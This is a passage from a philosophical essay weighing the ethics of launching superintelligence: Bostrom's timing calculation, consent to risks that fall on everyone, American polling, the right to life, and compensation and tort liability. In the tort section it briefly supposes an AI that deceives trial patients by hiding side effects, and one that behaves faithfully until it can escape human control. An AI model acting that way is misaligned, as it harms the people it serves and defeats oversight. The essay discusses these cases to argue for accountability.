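The calculation so far counts 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way. Few would toss a coin that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails, even if heads also paid $10,000. He therefore redoes the calculation with each extra year worth a little less than the one before, using a curve based on studies of how people value years of life. The results are somewhat more cautious. For example, if life after a successful launch is twice as good and future years are discounted by 3%, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from zero to 1.1 years.

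The curve seems too gentle, though. It makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Someone with 40 years left who valued life this way would refuse to toss the coin for 80 years but accept for 103. Most people would surely refuse that too. The curve may describe how patients compare 10 years with 20, but nobody has experience choosing between 40 years and 1,400.

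On the other hand, a steeper curve has to be extremely steep to rule out the risks that AI developers talk about. If a person cares only about how long she lives and weighs outcomes by their probabilities, she should refuse a 10% risk only if 1,400 years are less than 1.12 times as good as 40. It would be strange to value more than a thousand extra healthy years so little. So valuing each extra year less than the last can explain why someone would refuse a 50% risk, but it does not easily explain why she would refuse 10% when the alternative is never to launch.

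Another possible reason is that she gives extra weight to the worst that could happen, which isn't obviously irrational. A surgeon doesn't overrule a cautious patient just because the operation would raise her life expectancy, and a cautious person could reasonably object when a company makes the choice for her. The objection is stronger when there is a safer alternative. If she waits, she might still get the 1,400 years at a risk of 5%, rather than the 20% she would face now.

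### What people actually want

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the calculation leaves out most of what people care about. If you asked an ordinary person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he thinks, she would not say 95%, or 20%, or even 1%. She would wonder what you had been smoking. He adds that people might be confused about their own interests, but that it would be paternalism to impose such a gamble on them for that reason. (He also complains that the paper never mentions consent.)

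The imagined answer is weaker evidence than it looks. An ordinary person may well be laughing at the idea of living to 1,000 rather than refusing the odds, and seriously ill people do accept dangerous operations. Contractualists also don't need to survey people, since Scanlon asks what reasons people in a given position have. But Häggström is right that those reasons include more than living longer. People want their children to grow up, and many want humanity to continue after their own deaths.

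Bostrom considers people's concern for their families and thinks it roughly cancels out. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren may want an earlier one for hers. However, a launch that goes wrong is worse for a family than a delayed one. If the launch waits, the old mostly die before the young, which is the order nearly all parents would choose, whereas if it goes wrong, parents and children die together. A woman of 70 who would gain a little from launching now could reasonably give that up to lower her grandson's risk of dying in a catastrophe from 20% to 5%.

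A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised a similar objection, that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. The critic also complained that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that most technology is already a mystery to most people, and that superintelligence could help them understand the world, for instance by explaining it better. He said the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk, which he had put off and might never write. He presumes that the patient makes the final decision about the surgery, and he thinks someone can usefully work out the odds for her first.

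These replies are reasonable as a defence of the paper, but they make it much less useful for defending a launch. A person's wish for humanity to survive is one of her own interests, not just a concern for hypothetical future people, so a calculation that leaves it out cannot show that the gamble is good for her.

Another critic imagined earlier generations following the same reasoning. On the simplest version of the model, they should have accepted any scheme with more than about a 3% chance of giving them 1,400 years, even if it would otherwise have killed everyone. We would probably not be here if they had tried. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but he warns that people who value only their own survival should accept even greater risks. Humanity can wait much longer than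 any of its members because it does not share their high risk of death from ordinary causes.

Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex view, like one caucus in a parliament, and that it is worth finding out what that part implies. He writes in the paper that its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström calls this sort of caveat a deniability clause, which would let Bostrom disown the recklessness of his conclusions while policymakers act on them. Bostrom granted in the discussion that people might plausibly quote the paper carelessly.

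Bostrom's paper defines the probability of doom as the probability that AI kills everyone. He says the tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could be higher than the tolerable probability of doom, perhaps 100%, because such a system might leave many people alive. But permanent loss of control is also a catastrophe, and his model includes no outcome worse than death, which it values at zero. If a hostile system might keep people alive in conditions worse than death, the risk a person should accept would be lower than his figures suggest.

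### Whether the cures would reach everyone

All of these calculations use the same 1,400 years for every survivor. Yet many people now die of diseases that doctors in richer places can cure, and a company or government that controlled the new medicine might not share it. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but says such questions are outside the scope of his paper. But his argument from priority to the worse off depends on them, because the poor gain most from an early launch only if they get the medicine.

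A farmer who was certain to get nothing from superintelligence would lose from any risky launch, but even a small chance of getting the treatments could make him better off. Suppose he has a 1% chance of living 1,400 years after a successful launch and will otherwise live his normal 40. His average would then be 53.6 years, so he gains from a launch with a risk of up to 25%, compared with no launch at all. Almost anyone could hope for a 1% chance, so the companies have a better reply here than they usually get credit for.

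But a contractualist should also compare the launch with one that happens after the company or its government has guaranteed everyone access. If the farmer has only a 1% chance of treatment, a launch today at a 20% risk gives him about 43 expected years. The same launch with a guarantee gives him 1,120, about 1,077 more. The old woman would lose much less, 624 years, from a ten-year wait. So even if arranging the guarantee took all ten years, the farmer's complaint about launching without it would be stronger than her complaint about the delay.

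The company might answer that new medicines usually get cheaper, so the farmer would eventually receive them. That is a good answer if he is 30, because he will probably still be alive in twenty years. It doesn't help his grandmother, who may have the most to gain from a quick launch and the least chance of living until the treatment reaches her village.

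## Consent to a risk that falls on everyone

Suppose a surgeon is certain that an operation would give a woman twenty more years of life, but she refuses it. If she is a competent adult, he may not operate, even if her reasons are poor. So even if Bostrom's figures showed that an early launch was a good bet for everyone alive, that would not give an AI company permission to launch. Premise 5 of the argument against building superintelligence is that the people at risk have not given their permission.

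Consent counts only if it meets several conditions. In surgery, for example, the patient must be able to understand the decision, so a small child or someone who is very drunk cannot consent. The surgeon must have told her what he plans to do, what could go wrong and what her alternatives are. She must not have agreed because of a threat. And she must actually agree, since privately thinking the operation is sensible does not give the surgeon permission.

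The ban on cutting people open protects each person's control over her own body, so she can lift it by consenting. Similarly, taking a bicycle is not theft if the owner agrees to lend it. If the patient accepts a 10% risk of dying and then dies, the surgeon has harmed her without wronging her. Beth, by contrast, seems to have wronged Adam without harming him when she drove past him drunk.

A patient's consent to surgery has limits. If the surgeon told her the risk was 2% but privately thought it was 20%, she did not consent to the operation he performed. Agreeing to an operation this year doesn't cover another one next year, just as accepting the risk of one AI model doesn't mean accepting the risk of its successor. She can also consent only for herself. Surgeons can easily respect this by operating only on patients who agree, but an AI company cannot do the same, because a system that could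 kill everyone endangers the people who refused along with those who agreed.

### A veto for everyone

The simplest way to extend the medical rule would be to ask everyone and go ahead only if nobody refused. Hansson discussed this in 2006, and Häggström explains the dilemma it creates. If every affected person has a veto, nobody can carry out a project that affects many people, and the technical progress that has made the world richer stops. But Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call a weaker rule "informed consent", because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

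Häggström thinks the closest parallel in the literature may be geoengineering, which Wong discussed in 2016. A country might, for example, spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It could not limit the cooling to countries that had agreed, and a farmer whose rains failed as a result could not have opted out.

If each of eight billion people has a veto, permission is practically impossible to get. Even if 99.9% agreed to a launch, eight million people would refuse, some perhaps hoping to be paid. Häggström himself accepts that requiring everyone's consent amounts to a blanket prohibition, which he calls "a bit much".

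The dilemma is less severe if the veto covers fewer acts. A doctor needs a patient's permission to operate on her but not to open a window in the ward, although the draught might conceivably kill her. Similarly, a veto could apply only to acts with a serious chance of killing the person who objects. People could still have built railways and power stations, because neither had a 5% chance of killing everyone alive. This narrower veto would need a probability threshold, which raises its own problems, and one spiteful person could still use it to keep a cure from millions. But it would not have stopped technical progress, so the history of technology is a weak argument against it.

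### Consent through use

A company might say that its customers have already agreed to the risk. In the seventeenth century John Locke argued that people tacitly consent to a country's government even by travelling on its roads. David Hume replied that we might as well say a man who was carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, when his only way to leave is to jump into the sea.

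Hume's reply fits AI well, since avoiding the companies' products does not make anyone safer. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 American adults, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 46% used AI tools at least weekly, while 44% had used them very little or never. Both groups face the same chance of dying in an AI catastrophe.

The users have not consented either. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe agrees at most to use the chatbot. Nobody has told her that this counts as accepting a chance of death from a different system the company may build later, and an act cannot express consent if the person doing it has no idea that others will take it as consent.

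The companies' own staff come closer to consenting. The 1,171 employees who warned of "a real risk" in July 2026 knew more about the danger than almost anyone, so those who stayed in their jobs may have a weaker complaint about the risk to themselves. Even this is doubtful, because resigning would hardly have made them safer.

People may also seem to accept superintelligence because they think it is coming anyway. In the institute's survey, 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI, but expecting this does not mean they consented to it.

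### What people would agree to if they knew more

A surgeon operates on an unconscious accident victim without asking, because the patient would almost certainly agree if she could. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. Surgeons rely on it only because they can't ask her. Once she wakes up, her actual answer counts, and the surgeon cannot overrule it by insisting that she would agree if she thought more clearly. An AI company could ask most adults, so hypothetical consent could at best stand in for the consent of people who cannot answer, such as babies.

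Hypothetical consent, when applied to everyone else, becomes the claim that the gamble is in their interest, and even the surgeon could say that about the reluctant patient. Hypothetical consent would have some force of its own if people became more willing to accept the risk as they learned more, but the evidence on this is mixed. The Future of Life Institute tested its respondents on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But the test covered whether AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so people who follow alarming news about AI would tend to do well on it. Professional expertise was associated with the opposite attitude, with 52% of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supporting unrestricted development.

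The same survey fits badly with the idea that people would accept the gamble if they understood their own interests. On Bostrom's figures, the old gain most from an early launch. Yet the respondents who opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions were older than average, and 45% of them were at least 55. Those who favoured it were younger, with 39% under 35. This doesn't refute Bostrom, because nobody told the respondents that a launch might give them 1,400 more years. Perhaps the older ones didn't believe that a cure for ageing would arrive in time. But a company that wants to justify a launch by what old people would accept has some reason to ask them whether they accept it.

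### Consent when the experts disagree

Experts' estimates run from almost zero to near certainty, so nobody can tell the public the true odds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of AI experts in which those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. This suggests that some experts disagree because they have read different things. It doesn't show that the worried experts are right, since people who worry about a danger are more likely to read about it.

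People can consent to a risk even when experts disagree about how large it is. Suppose one surgeon tells a patient that an operation is safe and another tells her it will kill her. She can still agree to it if she knows what both of them think. Volunteers in the first trials of new drugs also accept risks that nobody can measure. But the patient would be agreeing to a gamble with unknown odds, and her surgeon would have to tell her so. Similarly, an AI company would have to tell people how widely estimates of the risk vary, what its own staff believe and what would happen if it waited.

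Meaningful consent would also require people to believe whoever explains the risk to them. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that when the polling firm Public First asked about AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity, 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Like a patient who takes her surgeon's warning for a sales pitch, people who dismiss these warnings as marketing have not understood the risk, and their consent would count for little.

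Consent must also be free. Voters might accept a launch only because they fear a careless foreign rival will otherwise launch first. A patient who agrees to surgery because she is ill still consents freely, since the surgeon did not make her ill. The AI companies helped start the race that makes refusing dangerous, so they are more like a surgeon who poisons his patient and then offers to operate.

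### Majorities, governments and treaties

Häggström concludes that medical-style informed consent doesn't suit projects on this scale. He asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025 he thought none of this existed. He also argued that consent would be necessary even if the plans succeeded, because they would upend the job market and transform society. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the consent of at least "a solid majority of the world's population".

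If 60% of eight billion people agreed, 3.2 billion would not have. Whether the majority may bind the rest depends on the decision. Suppose two of the three passengers in Häggström's taxi want to jump the bridge and the third does not. The driver should wait, because waiting delays the other two by only five minutes. Suppose instead that ten people are in a lifeboat with little water. They can row to shore through dangerous surf or stay where they are and hope for a ship. They cannot split up, and either choice may kill them. A vote seems a fair way to decide, and the people outvoted could not reasonably call it an outrage.

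In the lifeboat, the people who lose the vote still haven't consented. An equal say in a choice the group can't avoid answers their complaint about being dominated better than their complaint about being killed. Superintelligence is like the lifeboat for a woman who will die of cancer next year, but more like the taxi for her healthy grandson, who has less to fear from waiting. So a majority vote can justify the risk only to the extent that waiting is dangerous too. Voters who lose an ordinary election can also hope to win the next one, which would be impossible after extinction.

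Children make up about 30% of the world's population and have no vote. Parents can consent for them, but mainly to things that are good for the child. A mother may accept a risky operation for her sick son, but she may not enter her healthy daughter in a dangerous experiment to help other people's children. Parents of sick children and parents of healthy ones could therefore reasonably disagree about the same AI launch, and the decision would apply to all their children.

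Foreigners have no vote either if one country decides, so a referendum in the United States would leave out about 96% of the people at risk. Governments could instead agree to a launch on their citizens' behalf, but it is hard to see how a dictator could consent for people who cannot remove him. A treaty also binds only the states that join it, so one permitting a launch would need the agreement of nearly every country. This brings back the veto, though fewer than 200 governments would hold it instead of eight billion people.

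A treaty to stop superintelligence would be easier to get than everyone's consent, because it would mainly need agreement from the countries able to build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes the race to build it as a collective action problem that only coordination among all relevant companies and governments can solve. It mentions that Elon Musk has said he takes part because he believes someone would build superintelligence without him. An effective treaty would remove that reason.

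People not yet born cannot consent to a risk. If imposing a risk on them required their consent, it would be wrong to build a city or have a child. A government could appoint a trustee to speak for them, but the trustee would have to judge their interests without knowing whether they would ever exist.

| Form of consent | Dissenters | Children | Foreigners | People not yet born |
|---|---|---|---|---|
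| Everyone agrees | Any one of them can stop the launch | Parents answer for them | Have the same veto as anyone else | Nobody can ask them |
| People use AI products | Remain at risk if they stop | Cannot validly agree | Remain at risk if they never start | Have not used anything |
| People would agree if informed | Others decide what they would say | Others decide what they would say | Others decide what they would say | Others decide what they would say |
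| One country votes | Lose the vote | Have no vote | Have no vote | Have no vote |
| The whole world votes | Lose the vote | Have no vote | Have an equal vote | Have no vote |
| Every state signs a treaty | Depend on their government | Depend on their government | Depend on their own government | A trustee might speak for them |

People might also consent to let someone else decide, as a patient may tell her doctor to do whatever he thinks best. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the top choices were international scientific organisations and national regulators, with AI companies in fourth place.

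### Who is asking for consent

Some critics of the companies complain mainly that nobody has asked the people at risk. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to the claim that rushing would save the sick and dying. They write that, as far as they know, nobody has asked these people whether they would endanger their families and countrymen for a chance of a cure, and nobody has asked the families either. This is a fair challenge to anyone who defends a launch on behalf of the sick. If asked, many dying patients might say yes, but they could consent only for themselves, not for their families.

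The best-known demand is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and until its development has "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The AI Safety Newsletter later counted more than 50,000 signatures. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

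The two conditions correspond to two premises of the argument against building superintelligence. A scientific consensus on safety would undermine premise 3, that building it imposes a large enough chance of death, and public support would weaken premise 5. Either might give a company the start of a defence, but the statement requires both. Requiring both makes sense if consent has to be informed, because the public could hardly give informed support while scientists still disagreed about whether the system would kill people. It also means that a company with a provably safe system would still need public support before changing everybody's life.

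However, the statement does not specify which public must give its "strong public buy-in" or how strong that support must be. If American opinion is enough, most of the people at risk have no say. If favorable polls are enough, a company could win support through advertising. These details determine whether the condition amounts to consent, though a signatory could reply that a one-sentence statement has to leave them to governments.

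When the statement came out, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." He added that his institute had asked, and that people thought it was unacceptable. The institute had surveyed 2,000 adults, all in the United States.

### What Americans tell pollsters

A poll can show that consent is missing but cannot supply it, because answering a pollster doesn't authorise anyone to do anything. The best recent polls are all American.

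The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises the survey Aguirre discussed. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of likely voters. Several more polls followed in September 2026, after the heads of leading companies publicly warned about AI. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) report the one by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with America's technological lead.

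| Poll | Sample | What people had to judge | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable; 5% as quickly as possible |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, 10–11 June 2026 | A statement that companies must prove they can control smarter-than-human AI before building it | 82% agreed |
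| The Express Tribune, on the Public First poll | 2,064 US adults, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits | 48% pause; 31% continue |
| Ortutay and Sanders, on the AP-NORC poll | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Which of four options AI companies should take | 30% stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems; 47% slow down |
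| Gallup | US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first even if that means fewer rules | 80% keep the rules; 9% speed first |

The wording of the question affects the results. The AI Policy Institute asked respondents only to agree or disagree with a statement that mentioned no drawbacks, which makes agreement easy. Public First mentioned the benefits of continuing, and support for a pause fell below half. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, told respondents about "extreme risks" before asking what they thought, though it also mentioned "enormous benefits". But Gallup's partner has no obvious reason to want a slowdown, and large majorities still preferred safety to speed. Quinnipiac got a similar result when it asked directly. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten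 Human Survival* (2026), 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety above staying at the forefront of innovation, and 14% chose innovation.

So Americans have not agreed to the present pace, but few want to give the technology up. Only 30% of the Future of Life Institute's respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and about a third would accept it once someone had shown that it was safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans want to slow development rather than stop it. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, went too far when he said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, because he counted everyone who did not choose the fastest option, including people who were unsure.

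None of these polls asked what chance of death people would accept in return for what benefit. Public First came closest by asking how great the danger was. In its poll, 17% said advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant, and 26% called it moderate. Many of these people must think the danger is greater than the typical AI researcher does. A company could reasonably say that some of them would be more willing to accept the risk if they heard that the researchers' median estimate was 5%, but it would still have to persuade them to accept a 5% risk.

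### Earlier technologies, and people who want AI sooner

Defenders of AI companies can reply that no technology has ever had this kind of consent. Nobody held a global vote on cars, coal or the internet, and cars and coal have killed millions of people. If lack of consent makes developing AI wrong, it seems to make most of modern life wrong too.

People did get a say in these technologies, though, because they could respond to what went wrong. After cars started killing people, voters demanded speed limits and seat belts, and towns could keep cars out of their centres. This consent was only partial and came too late for the early victims, but cars were never going to kill everyone before voters could respond. The inventors of the car also didn't believe that it had a 10% chance of ending humanity. The Trinity test is a better precedent, but its planners didn't ask for the public's consent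 either, and few people cite that as a good way to treat the public.

A second reply is that a halt is also imposed on people. Nobody has asked the 31% who want development to continue whether they accept a pause, and some of them may die while they wait. They could ask why waiting doesn't require everyone's consent if launching does.

The two rules cannot both hold, because the company must either launch or wait. Someone who believes in a constraint against killing can explain why consent matters more for launching than for waiting. A surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate but doesn't need it in the same way to decline. Anyone who thinks that killing and letting die are equally bad will reject this explanation and see no reason to treat waiting as the default. So premise 5 depends on premise 1 and, on its own, gives little reason to people who judge only by outcomes.

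People who want the gamble can also object that a government ban would stop them from taking it. A 2018 American law lets people with life-threatening illnesses try some drugs that regulators have not approved, and the argument for it is that the risk falls on the patients who choose it. If a company could test a superintelligence on an island of volunteers without endangering anyone else, outsiders would have a much weaker case for stopping it. But nobody knows how to confine the danger to the volunteers. They can accept the risk for themselves but not for everyone else, just as two of the taxi's passengers cannot accept it for the third.

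The heads of the AI companies are in a weak position to argue that the public has already accepted their pace. According to The Express Tribune, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all called for slower development of advanced AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

### The right to life

Governments may have a duty to act whether or not their citizens have consented to the risk. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They start from the right to life in human rights law, which they read as requiring states to protect people from threats to their lives as well as to refrain from killing them.

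Druzin and colleagues combine this with the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law. The principle holds that when something could cause serious and irreversible harm, states should not put off preventive measures just because the science is uncertain. They consider this a general principle of international law, so they think it also shapes what the right to life requires. Experts disagree about how likely extinction is, but they generally accept that the chance is above zero. Given the stakes, Druzin and colleagues conclude that states may not wait for the experts to settle their disagreement.

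They found that existing rules did not meet this duty. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires a way to switch off certain systems but does not deal directly with extinction. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI does not deal with extinction specifically either. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill aimed partly at catastrophic risks.

On this argument, human rights limit what majorities may do, so a state would still owe protection to a woman who voted against building superintelligence in a referendum and lost. Her baby, who had no vote, would have the same right to protection.

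How much the law requires is still uncertain, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle. A duty to regulate is also much weaker than a duty to prohibit. A state might meet its duty to regulate by inspecting the companies and testing their systems, and then allow a launch with a 1% chance of killing everyone. Sick people could also appeal to the right to life and ask their government to hurry. States usually have more freedom to decide how to fight disease than to decide whether a company may endanger the public, though that answer will not satisfy someone with a year to live.

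The duty also falls on states, so it does not show that a company wrongs anyone. States owe human rights duties mainly to people on their territory or under their control, so a farmer in Kenya may have no legal claim against the United States, even if a system built in California could kill him. Kenya owes him protection but has no power to stop the system's launch.

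## Compensation when the harm may leave no one to compensate

The owners of a chemical plant do not need the consent of every household nearby, but they have to pay if the plant poisons someone's land. So compensation may excuse some risks that people never agreed to. Premise 6 of the argument against building superintelligence is that AI companies cannot use this excuse, because nobody could compensate the people they put at risk.

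### Paying instead of asking

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks why people should not be free to violate one another's rights as long as they afterwards pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened.

One of his objections is that this is unfair even when the victim is fully compensated. Suppose you would rent me your field for as little as $500 and I would pay up to $5,000. If we bargained, we would settle somewhere in between. If I use the field without asking and send you $500, I keep the whole gain. Nozick calls the price we would have agreed on market compensation, and it is usually higher than full compensation, here $500.

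Nozick also points to fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke his arm in a fall and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour was lucky. But if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he would spend the month afraid. People who received the threat but were never hurt would have felt the same fear and received nothing. Nozick therefore thinks payment can replace consent only when consent is impossible or very expensive to get and the act does not cause this kind of fear. An AI company could argue that bargaining with eight billion people is very expensive, but it would be harder to argue that its work frightens nobody.

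Nozick lists three policies for acts that might harm someone: ban the act, allow it if the agent pays those it actually harms, or allow it if the agent pays everyone it puts at risk. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues that either kind of payment can fully make up for a risk. If you face a one-in-ten chance of losing $100, I can give you $10 now or guarantee to repay the $100 if you lose it. He prefers the guarantee for most risks because it requires far fewer payments. If ten thousand people each face a one-in-10,000 risk, it requires one payment on average instead of ten thousand. The guarantee also works when nobody knows the odds.

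Both policies have trouble with everyday risks. If a driver had to pay everyone he endangered, he would owe a tiny sum to each pedestrian he passed, and the paralysis problem would return in the form of unmanageable paperwork. Paying only the injured is manageable, but it gives nothing to Adam, whom Beth narrowly missed when she drove home drunk. McCarthy can answer that while Adam was in danger, he had a valuable guarantee of compensation if he was hurt. But he had that guarantee only if Beth could have paid, so people would need insurance against every harm they might do, even a fire started by a toaster. Nozick was also uneasy about this, because banning uninsured risks penalizes people who may never hurt anyone, while allowing them leaves others to bear any uncompensated harm.

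Some philosophers reject the idea that anyone who infringes a right owes compensation. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* rejects it partly because of cases in which the infringer is blameless. Those cases would do little to excuse a company that knew about the danger before it launched.

### What we owe Jeb

Jeb, the Amish farmer who lost an arm to a falling piece of a plane, is a simpler case because he survived and money can help him. Rahul Kumar, who defends the ex ante view, would allow flying if airlines take proper care and anyone they injure has a claim to compensation. Yunmeng Cai similarly requires a guarantee that compensation will reasonably reduce the victim's harm. Endörfer agrees that Jeb should be compensated but argues that contractualists who judge risks beforehand cannot explain why.

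Endörfer compares two schemes. One pays $500,000 to anyone whom debris hits, which he assumes fully makes up for the injury. The other pays 50 cents to everyone who lives under a flight path and nothing more to the injured. Since each of the ten million people at risk has a one-in-a-million chance of injury, both schemes are worth 50 cents to each of them beforehand, and both cost $5 million on average. So on the ex ante view there is no reason to prefer the first scheme, and the second would be better if it paid a dollar. Jeb would then lie in hospital without an arm while the airline reminded him that he had already received his dollar. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

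An ex ante contractualist might reply that we still have a duty to help injured people, whatever we paid them beforehand. Endörfer asks how much help this duty requires. If it is worth $500,000 to Jeb, ex post contractualists can rely on it too and allow flying, so the ex ante view loses its main advantage, that it forbids less. If it covers only a ride to hospital, Jeb is still much worse off than he could easily be.

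A better reply is that most people are cautious and would rather have insurance than 50 cents. Endörfer answers that a larger sum, perhaps $10,000, would persuade them to go without it. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, but contractualists do not add up costs across people, so they would not object to the total if enough people shared the bill. This version seems to me weaker than his original example. Jeb could have insured his arm with a tiny part of his $10,000, and if he knowingly kept the money instead, it is less callous to hold him to his choice. The objection is strongest when the payment is trivial or when nobody will sell the insurance.

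Ex post contractualists can easily require full payment because they look at Jeb's situation after the accident. Until he is paid, his complaint is stronger than any traveller's, and after that flying can go ahead. But they don't think payment can make everything permissible. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets someone load five bullets into a six-chamber gun, fire once at a stranger's legs and then pay for the damage. People could reject that rule because of how it treats them, even if the payments were generous.

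Death is the hardest case, because money cannot make a dead person better off. Endörfer thinks that if debris would kill Jeb, ex post contractualists may have to forbid flights over him. They can still let ambulances speed if speeding kills one person and saves two, because the second life saved breaks the tie between one death and another. They cannot justify a holiday flight this way. Endörfer accepts this and suggests that perhaps we should not route planes over people's homes.

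### After an extinction

Nozick suggests an ingenious way to compensate people for ordinary deaths while they are still alive. Suppose a company must pay your estate if it kills you. You could sell the right to that payment in advance and spend the proceeds. If the payment were $10 million and your chance of being killed this way were one in a million, a buyer might give you nearly $10.

The trick works only if the buyer outlives you. Nobody would pay anything for a right to collect money after human extinction. An insurer could offer cover against extinction almost for free, because no customer would ever claim. Extinction would also leave no heirs, no court and no company to sue. If the catastrophe were instead a permanent loss of control, people might survive to claim, but the company would probably have nothing left to pay them with.

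So McCarthy's guarantee, which has the advantage of requiring no estimate of the odds, is unavailable for extinction. An AI company could only pay people for being at risk, and to set the amount, it would need to know the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure.

Endörfer's objection is also much weaker here. It was callous to refuse Jeb money that would have helped him, but nobody can help the victims of an extinction afterwards, so an ex ante contractualist who offers payment only in advance withholds nothing from them. The ex post view is now the one with a problem, because it usually makes a dangerous activity acceptable by compensating the victims after the harm, which is impossible in this case.

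Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, looks for a principle that would rule out the kind of large-scale risks that have ended in catastrophe but still allow desirable progress. As her title suggests, one candidate is that people may take such risks only if they could repair the losses. This would rule out risking extinction. But if it applied to each victim separately, it would also rule out cars, since nobody can repair a road death. It is more plausible as a rule about whole societies. After a dam bursts, a town can support the victims' families, rebuild, and decide not to build another dam.

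### Punitive damages for near misses

Most AI accidents would leave people to compensate. If an AI system gives patients the wrong dose or shuts down a city's electricity, the victims can sue for their injuries under tort law, and the developer can pay them as the airline pays Jeb. But Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that compensation would not be feasible. A company that will never have to pay for such a catastrophe has no financial reason to spend money on preventing it.

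Weil, a law professor, proposes to collect part of that bill early. Suppose a drug company uses an AI system to run a trial, and the system hides side effects from the patients to keep them from dropping out. Some of them fall ill. A court would normally order the developer to pay for their injuries. But the case also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people to get what it wanted. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a system with a better grasp of its situation might have served its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, an extra payment on top of compensation, to reflect the catastrophe that the developer risked. He calls such a case a near miss, although unlike Adam's it has real victims.

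These damages could be very large. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and we value each life at $10 million. The expected loss is $80 billion. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a near miss would reveal the danger first, the court would have to award $800 billion after the near miss for the developer to face the full expected loss. Very few companies could pay that. If the chance of extinction were 1%, the award would have to be $8 quadrillion, which nobody could pay. A developer that would go bankrupt paying a small part of this sum has no financial reason to care about the rest.

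Insurance would help a little. Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance, with larger policies for models with more dangerous abilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which advertised a talk by him in February. An insurer would have its own money at stake, so it would want to inspect the system before covering it. No insurer could cover $8 quadrillion either, but an insurer's refusal to cover a model at all would give the public useful information.

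Weil wants to make American tort law much stricter. When he described it in February 2024, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, victims had to prove negligence, and courts could award punitive damages only within tight limits. He proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system does even if the developer was careful. This matters for AI because a developer might follow every standard practice and still release something dangerous if those practices are not good enough.

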